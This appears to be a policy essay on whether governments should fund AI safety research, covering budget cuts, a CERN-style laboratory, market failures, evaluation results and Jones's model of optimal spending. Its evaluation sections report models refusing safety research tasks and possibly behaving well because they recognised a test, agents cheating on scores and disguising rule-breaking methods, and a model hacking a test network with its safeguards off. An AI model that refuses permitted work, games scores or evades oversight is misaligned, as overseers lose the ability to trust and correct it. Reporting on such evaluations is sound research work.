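Of the agencies compared here, the NSF would lose the largest share of its budget. The administration asked for $3.96 billion in ordinary yearly funding, 55% less than in fiscal 2026. It expects the NSF to make 2,100 research grants at that level, down from 5,800. The NIH's budget would fall about 16%, to $41.2 billion, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' figures. The AAU, which represents leading research universities, puts the cut at 12%, counting only what it calls base funding.

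Some of the cuts are partly transfers. Funding for the Department of Energy's Office of Science would drop from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, but the request also moves $1.2 billion of its work to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That money would still support science, though chemists and biologists may well lose funding to computer scientists.

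Congress hasn't accepted the plan. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported in November that the House bill gives the NSF $7 billion and the Senate bill about $8.83 billion. A temporary funding law runs until 11 December, and negotiations continue. The largest cuts may not pass, since Congress provided $8.75 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2026 after the administration requested $3.9 billion. But a compromise between the two bills would probably still leave the agency with less than it has now.

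The proposed cuts weaken the claim that AI safety research is uniquely neglected, at least as a claim about the direction of budgets. The same budget request that would cut the NSF's budget by more than half would raise funding for NIST's AI centre from $11 million to $28 million. Britain has also just promised its institute more funding. If the NSF received only the requested amount, it would fund about 7% of research proposals, so an American physicist would have roughly the same chance of funding as alignment researchers had at the Alignment Project.

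The claim is stronger if it is about the size of budgets. Even at $3.96 billion, the NSF would have 33 times what the four governments spend on AI safety. Supporters of more safety funding also don't need the word "uniquely", because their case rests on what the research could prevent, and a cut to astronomy doesn't change that.

Safety research would also lose money in the general decline. The request would cut the NSF's AI funding by $310 million from its fiscal 2025 level. Scientific American reports that the administration plans to expand applied AI research at the defence and energy departments, but university researchers who study why models fail are more likely to depend on the NSF. If safety research made up only 5% of the lost funding, it would lose about $15 million, nearly as much as the $17 million increase for NIST's centre.

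A cut in public funding would do less immediate damage to AI safety than to most basic research, such as particle physics, because foundations already outspend governments on AI safety by about 15 to 1. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital can't replace public investment in basic science. A cut would still leave AI safety even more dependent on a few donors.

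### CERN as a model for safety research

Some people want governments to fund AI research jointly, as they do particle physics. One argument for funding safety research this way is its cost. No university could afford the Large Hadron Collider, and hardly any can afford enough chips to study how large models behave during training. If governments shared a facility costing $500 million a year and Britain paid 15%, as it does at CERN, British researchers would get access to the facility for $75 million a year.

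CERN also shows that countries can keep a shared laboratory going through changes of government. It began with 12 members and now has 25, and their delegates govern it through a council. Its members publish their results openly. Two separate teams, using different detectors called ATLAS and CMS, checked each other's evidence for the Higgs boson, the particle that CERN announced in 2012. AI safety could use that kind of independent checking, since a lab that reports its own model as safe has a commercial interest in the answer. (The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for inspecting companies and countries, which is a different job.)

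One objection is that safety research is too scattered to need a single instrument. Particle physicists agree that they need high-energy collisions, but the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed were choosing among 105 research areas, and the Alignment Project's grants range from economic theory to new training methods. Much of this work needs good researchers and a modest number of chips, so grants like the NSF's would suit it better. A large laboratory could also narrow the field too early, because researchers have good reason to propose projects that use a machine once governments have paid for it.

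Speed is a bigger problem. CERN's next collider would need a 91-kilometre tunnel and cost about CHF 15 billion, and CERN expects its council to consider approval around 2028. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year. Public computing facilities can also be slow to arrive. The NSF issued the call that led to its new Leadership-Class Computing Facility in fiscal 2017, awarded the construction contract in July 2024 and expects to accept the finished facility in fiscal 2027. Construction accounts for only about three of those ten years, and the rest went mostly on an earlier machine, design and reviews. This suggests that governments could move much faster if they were willing to accept more risk of waste.

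A shared laboratory would also struggle to match the companies' scale. CERN has the world's most powerful collider, so physicists who want the highest energies have to go there. But CERN's annual budget would pay for only about 7% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2026. Safety researchers at a facility with that budget could run serious experiments, but they couldn't train models as capable as the ones they were worried about.

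The money could also end up funding capabilities work. The European Commission described the computing centres planned under InvestAI as "akin to a CERN for AI", and their main purpose is to help Europeans build advanced models. Researchers can use the same chips to test a model's safety or to train a better model. A shared safety laboratory would need rules on what its users could do, and governments that wanted an economic return would have an incentive to loosen them.

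International agreements don't remove the risk of cuts either. ITER's partners also signed a treaty, yet the US administration wants to cut the American contribution by more than half in one year. ITER accounted for about 30% of the US fusion budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, and the 2027 request would cut its share to 10%. A partner that thinks a project is late and over budget can find better uses for the money at home, and there would be plenty of those in AI safety.

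The objections apply most strongly to a single large laboratory that employs the researchers and chooses their projects, and less strongly to sharing only what individual countries can't easily buy, mainly compute and access to advanced models. LIGO already works roughly this way, with a small budget that keeps two detectors running while scientists at many institutions analyse the data. A shared AI safety facility could save time by renting space in a commercial data centre, as the new NSF facility does, instead of building its own. It would still have to persuade frontier labs to let outsiders study their newest models. Otherwise, its researchers would be working on systems that the labs had already surpassed.

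## Why public money might be needed and what it can buy

Companies already pay for safety research, so the case for public funding depends on whether they leave valuable work undone. A standard argument in economics is that companies underinvest in research in general. Applied to AI safety, the argument has four premises: safety knowledge is partly a public good, its costs come before its benefits, those benefits spill over to rivals and the public, and companies that delay can lose ground to competitors.

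### Why companies might do too little

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid, and one person's use doesn't diminish it. A published method for making models less deceptive is a public good because every developer can use it at once. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, argue that markets probably produce too little innovation for this reason, and that evidence from advanced economies supports the theory. Safety knowledge is only partly a public good, because a company can keep a method secret or build a safeguard that works only on its own products. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether the idea also applies globally, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

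A company also has to pay for researchers and compute before it knows whether a safety method works, and the harm it hopes to prevent may be years away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives upfront costs and spillovers as reasons to suspect that too little exploratory safety research gets done. The paper is mainly about insurance as a remedy, but it describes public grants as essential.

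Spillovers are benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. When a company publishes a safety method, rivals can copy it and the public is better protected from harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, for example, the harm falls mainly on the victim, so preventing it mostly benefits people other than the developer.

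Competition penalizes labs for going slowly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives sooner has a better chance of winning the market, but it bears only part of the extra risk its speed creates, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. In the model, the labs finish in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interest. If one lab slows down unilaterally, its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

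As in Gan's model of a single lab, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. The common rule cuts that to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, while leaving labs free to race, cuts the chance only to 53.6%. The numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that if competition is the main problem, public funding for more safety research solves only part of it.

### A $100 million example

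Suppose a safety research project would cost a company $100 million and produce $300 million in total benefits. The company would capture 20% of the benefits, or $60 million, through better products and fewer lawsuits. It would lose $40 million, so it declines the project, even though society as a whole would have gained $200 million. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

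| Who decides | Share of benefit captured | Value, $ million | Result after the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 20% | 60 | Loses 40 |
| One company, with the benefit five years away | 20% | 37 | Loses 63 |
| One company that captures more | 40% | 120 | Gains 20 |
| All the labs together | 50% | 150 | Gains 50 |
| Society as a whole | 100% | 300 | Gains 200 |

The second row uses a discount rate of 10% a year, meaning the company values $1.10 next year the same as $1 now. At that rate the total benefit is still worth $186 million today, so the research remains worthwhile, although the delay gives the company more reason to refuse.

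In the first row, a government could make the project worthwhile for the company with a grant of slightly more than $40 million, rather than the whole $100 million. But officials rarely know what share a company captures. If the share is really 40%, the company would have done the research anyway, and the grant would only add to its profits.

The fourth row assumes that rival labs would gain a combined $90 million from using the results. The labs could then share the cost and come out ahead without public money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research, mainly to avoid a race to the bottom. Public money is therefore easiest to justify for research that mostly benefits people outside the industry.

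The 20% share is realistic for research in general. ITIF's *The Ratio of Societal to Private Returns From Investment in R&D* (2018) reports that society captured four-fifths of the returns to American research and development in 2015, up from three-quarters in 1980. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), an evidence review, also finds that society benefits much more than the companies that pay. There is little comparable evidence for AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic principles and studies of other fields.

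Capability research has spillovers too, so on this reasoning alone governments should subsidise it. But part of what a company gains from a better model is customers taken from its rivals, which doesn't benefit society. More capable models can also create risks for people other than their developers. Both effects push companies to spend too much on capabilities, while spillovers push them to spend too little, and it is uncertain which push is stronger. Rivalry gives companies much less reason to overspend on safety research.

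### Objections to the argument

Companies gain from making AI safe. In an interview in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the head of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team compares safety work to seat belts and airbags, without which people couldn't use the product. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that people who expect AI to be safe also point to companies' fear of lawsuits and prosecution. But Mills also describes pressure in the other direction. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the labs will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that money.

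Competition can increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to the same AI model, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses business to its rivals. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. But the company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of preventing accidents.

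Tsoy's model covers everyday failures but not catastrophic risks, which companies have weaker commercial incentives to prevent. Customers can't switch to another supplier after a catastrophe that affects everyone, and a company can't pay damages larger than its own value. The commercial argument therefore supports leaving work on chatbot politeness to companies rather than funding it with taxes, but it is a poor reason to leave research on severe harm to the market.

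Companies also publish a lot of safety work, which reduces the amount that governments need to fund. For example, Anthropic researchers released the code for one of the studies below, and anyone can build on it. But a company that publishes its work keeps a smaller share of the benefit, so it has less reason to do the next project unless it gains enough in reputation or recruitment.

Another objection is that the labs are better placed to do the research, since they have the newest models and many of the best researchers. The Anthropic manager in the Air Street Press interview advises people who think very advanced AI is close to join a frontier lab, because they will have more influence there. This argument is probably right for research that requires changing how a lab trains its models, but it is less convincing for tests whose results could cost the company money. O'Brien and colleagues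 note that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's abilities to meet regulatory standards, so they may search less thoroughly for hidden abilities.

Public grants can also displace private money. If a government pays for work that a company or foundation was about to fund, safety research gains nothing. Evidence from other industries, however, suggests that public funding increases private research spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. They used changes in defence research to separate the effect of government funding from other causes. The 2019 version of the study found that 10% more government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or firm.

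Those percentages can't be applied directly to AI safety. A 10% rise in the four governments' safety spending would be $12 million, while 5% of the estimated $2.1 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on safety compute is $105 million. An extra $12 million of public money is very unlikely to lead companies to add almost nine times as much.

Public money seems to have attracted private money to the Alignment Project, which grew after OpenAI and other partners joined, but the donors might otherwise have given the same sums to other safety work. Foundations may also move to other causes when governments fund safety research. If $100 million of new public funding led foundations to withdraw $40 million, safety research would gain only $60 million, and some other cause might gain the rest.

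Finally, some safety results speed up capability work, as training on human feedback did. One expert in O'Brien and colleagues' survey worried that the top-ranked research area, forecasting the new abilities that models gain as they grow, could do the same. Companies will already pay for safety research that improves their products, so governments can reduce the problem by funding other safety research, though they can't always tell in advance which results will help capabilities.

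### What public money has bought

Access to unreleased models is one of the most valuable things public money has helped secure. The AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI lab, where it had chances to sabotage the work, for example by weakening safeguards or slipping bugs into monitoring tools.

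In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models. Two of them, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of its Opus 4.5, often refused some of the research tasks. Open refusal is less alarming than secret sabotage, but it is a problem for anyone who wants AI to do safety research. The sabotage finding is also weakened by the possibility that a model behaved well because it recognised the simulation.

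The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a hacking test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the designers planted no weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute.

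These attempts are a useful warning about how cheap an attack might become if a model of similar ability lacked safeguards. They don't show that a member of the public could use this model to break into a real company, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Models that anyone can download lag the leading closed models by four to seven months, which suggests how long defenders might have before a model of similar ability is available without safeguards. The lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025.

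Public money has also paid for research and tools that others can use. The AI Security Institute published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and it gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. It is harder to tell how much safer any of this has made AI. The institute says its access to developers lets it support their safety decisions, but outsiders usually can't see whether a company changed a model or delayed its release because of a test. Companies might also have found some of the same problems themselves.

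Grants are even harder to judge. The Alignment Project announced its first winners only ten months ago, and many projects will need longer than that to produce a clear result. Besides cash, the AI Security Institute can offer grant holders cloud computing and advice from its alignment team. The advice takes staff time, which becomes harder to supply as the number of projects grows.

### What specialists would fund

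O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 survey is a useful guide to where more money could go. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each expert rated research areas in their own field from 1 to 5 on two questions. The first was whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The table shows six of the highest-ranked areas, then two the experts thought important but hard to advance with that sum.

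| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Experts rating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
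| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |

The experts preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, which fits what safety institutes already do. However, the order of the top areas means little because only three or four people rated most of them. The questions also favoured work that can show results within two years, so theory might have ranked higher if the survey had asked about ten years. For the security areas at the bottom of the table, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years.

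All but one of the experts named at least one area they thought was both important and likely to advance with the money. Still, giving $10 million to each of the 15 top-ranked areas over two years would cost only $75 million a year, less than two-thirds of what the four governments already spend on AI safety. The experts weren't asked what a second or third $10 million would achieve, so their answers support a modest increase in funding much better than a very large one.

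### How quickly the field could use more money

The supply of trained researchers is probably the tightest limit on what more money can buy. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Foundations expect to give $1.24 billion more to AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. If half of that increase went to technical research and each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including compute, the money would pay for about 1,240 more researchers, or about ten MATS cohorts. Other programmes train researchers too, and people can move from other fields, but a new researcher usually can't lead a project straight away.

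Applicants don't seem to be scarce. About 600 people reached the third stage of selection for the summer 2026 cohort's empirical projects alone, five times the usual number of places. There is nearly one mentor per fellow, so experienced supervisors are more likely to be the bottleneck, and training them takes years. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 31 experts favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, and five of them said without prompting that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. Money can therefore attract some people quickly, perhaps partly by drawing them away from capability work.

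Bloom and colleagues similarly judge that, for research in general, direct funding and tax credits work best in the short run, while training more scientists and admitting more skilled immigrants probably work better in the long run. A government that wanted a much larger safety field in five years would need to start with doctoral places and fellowships, even though these would produce little research at first.

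Public money can buy compute more easily than access to unreleased models. Governments can rent chips or give researchers time on public machines, but a bigger grant can't secure access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. The AI Security Institute already has early access through its relationships with companies, so it can spend new money on testing the latest models as long as the companies keep cooperating.

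### Whether AI agents can replace scarce researchers

If AI agents could do safety research well, a shortage of people would matter less, because funders could buy compute instead. In an Anthropic study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well agents do such research on ten model failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims and giving in to tricks that bypass safeguards.

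For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours.

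The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on tests they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a researcher's idea made no difference.

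An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips for training, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours to submit one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. The practical finding is still strong, because funders can afford 150 attempts by agents and could hardly pay people to make as many.

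A smaller experiment suggests the approach could work on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions may differ more in other ways.

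Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to disguise methods that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. An agent more determined to cheat would be harder to catch. The agents also had clear scores to aim at, and they can't reduce failures that nobody knows how to measure.

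Deciding what to study is one of the tasks without a clear score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another August study from Anthropic, tested how well models choose the better of two safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Across 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

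The human figure is also limited to pairs on which the researchers felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before the discussions, their agreement was only 53%. Choosing safety projects is therefore hard for experts too, and a funding panel can't assume that its first impressions are reliable. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

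Evidence on research judgement outside safety is mixed. Models choose the better next step in a research project about 64% of the time, up from 51% the previous November, according to an Anthropic essay quoted by Air Street Press. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that people later published. The models took up the same problems as human researchers but rarely chose the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind in their chance of success. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff.

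Funders can therefore already pay for AI agents in place of some scarce people, mainly to run and improve experiments with a clear measure of success. Agents can't yet replace the people who choose the problems, design the tests and decide whether the results mean that a model is safe. Those people may become scarcer, since cheap agents produce far more work for them to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AI Security Institute staff, explains why that checking could fail even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, in which case a hundred studies that agree could provide little more evidence than one. Later experiments expose such errors in most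 sciences, but in alignment people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

A government with new money could therefore buy enough agent time to run thousands of experiments within weeks at low cost. It would also need to pay people, at greater expense, to build tests for failures that no test covers and to check the agents' most important results independently.

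## How much it would be worth spending

How much a government should spend on AI safety depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much the money would reduce that risk, and how much people would give up to be safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones combines these in one model of the risk of human extinction. At the model's starting values, optimal spending is 15.8% of national income every year. That figure is probably much too high for those values, because the model seems to use inconsistent units of time. But the method is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

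### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes what people pay for small changes in risk, not what a particular person's life is worth.

Some researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Others look at behaviour, such as what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Jones uses $10 million, which is now on the low side. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

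At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. The $10 million is the value of the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years, so the spending can be spread over many years. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that means $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per person. This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk.

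Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back economic activity in response, and GDP fell by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to Covid. In earlier work with two colleagues, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44%, Jones found that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

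### Consumption or safety

The model has one typical person, who divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk, *x*. A single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to get the highest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

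The best choice is the point where another dollar would do as much good spent on consumption as on safety. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, that point satisfies

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an elasticity of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption per person, which was $56,000 in 2023. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8%.

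Raising spending by 1% would lower a 1% risk by one in a million, which is worth $10 to someone who values their life at $10 million. For that person, spending should therefore rise until another 1% costs $10, which happens at $1,000 per person.

A fixed elasticity is only a rough guide, since the first billion dollars may achieve more than the hundredth. For the full model, Jones uses a function in which each dollar removes less risk than the one before:

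δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx).

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ0 | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| N | Number of people, scaled to 1 | 1 | – |
| x | Spending per person | Chosen in the model | – |
| α | How quickly total spending, Nx, lowers the risk | Set by ξ and T | – |
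| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The term exp(−αNx) equals 1 when nobody spends anything and shrinks towards zero as spending grows. Jones sets αN equal to −T × ln(1 − ξ), which is about 6.9 at baseline. Half of the 1% risk would remain however much was spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving a total risk of 0.75%.

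### Jones's results

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
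| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best amount to spend can be lower when spending is more effective, as in the row for 80%, because most of the removable risk is gone before the budget gets very large.

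Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing values at random from the ranges above and valuing a life at between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the mean rose to 20.7% and the share of zeros fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that spending on AI safety is worthwhile.

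A short test shows when the best amount is zero. Willingness to pay is what the person would give to remove all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. Discounting, and the ten years of life that have passed before the danger arrives, reduce the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. The removable risk is 0.5%, so willingness to pay is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6. Jones finds that spending nothing is best if

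ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

At baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If spending is one-fifth as effective, the product is 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the best amount to spend is zero. An initial risk of 0.1% gives 0.3, so the best amount is again zero. The best amount drops abruptly, from 7.2% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk to zero if it would remove less than about 15%.

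### A mismatch in the units

The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so a selfish person wouldn't accept the deal.

The likely cause is that income in the model covers ten years, while the value of a life is measured in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, a life is worth 18, not 180. The same problem affects the zero-spending test. Ten years of spending buys about ten times as much safety as one year but also costs ten times as much, so the length of the period, *T*, should cancel out. The baseline test then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which means the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would give zero too.

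With matching units and the other baseline values unchanged, spending on safety is still worthwhile if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. But Jones's claim that a 1% risk justifies very large budgets now holds only if safety work is much more effective than the baseline assumes.

A smaller version of the 1.8% result still holds. The $1,000 per person is a total for the whole period, not a yearly amount. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years, which is about 0.1% of GDP. Even this depends on the elasticity of 0.01. At $1,000 per person, Jones's own risk function implies an elasticity of about 0.004, which is why the simple rule supports some spending and the corrected model supports none.

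### How well spending works

Nobody has measured how much an extra dollar lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with an elasticity ten times higher than the paper's (0.1 instead of 0.01) and a risk ten times lower (0.1% instead of 1%). The slides also list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed questioned the 0.01. Later work hasn't measured the effect either, and Gan's compute model also has to assume it.

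Jones's function also assumes that spending can never increase the risk. Impatient_Longtermist's post uses Jones's model to argue that safety is underfunded, but one commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of making it worse. The history of training on human feedback makes this worry reasonable, though it is a stronger reason to spend carefully than to spend nothing.

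Another commenter objected that some charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than $10 million. But $5,000 is the cost of saving a stranger's life, while $10 million is what people would pay to protect their own. The objection matters more to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible than to a government deciding how much its own citizens would pay for safety.

### What counts as spending

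The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was lost output, such as cancelled flights and closed restaurants, which no government could have spent on research instead. People who stayed at home also lowered their own risk immediately, whereas someone who pays for alignment research has to hope that it works and that AI companies use it. The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices when a danger is visible, but not that a research programme of the same size would be worth the money.

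Jones's "mitigation" also covers much more than research. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests slowing AI development, or concentrating on narrow systems such as those for medical research. Most of the loss from a slowdown would be benefits of AI that people get later or not at all, and none of the loss would appear in a safety budget. So even if 1% of GDP were the right sacrifice, most of it might not be money for researchers. Lashkari doubts that a model can treat safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, because most leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

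One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 160 times what governments and foundations expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. In slides from August, Jones calls $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward" to justify, but the field has too few experienced supervisors to use even that much at once. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but said that it is far above current spending.

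Climate change may be a better precedent than Covid. Lashkari estimates that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it, which suggests a rich country can devote around 1% of its income to a long-term threat. But climate damage is easier to predict than damage from AI, and many of the ways to reduce it, such as building wind farms, are well understood.

### Where the risk estimates come from

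Jones supports the risk figures with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the question. The researchers disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. That version had no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, while Jones's model requires the chance of dying within a decade or two. Lashkari adds that the wording may have influenced the answers, and quotes critics who think the survey's organisers were already worried about extinction.

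In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Their median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI advances.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
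| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

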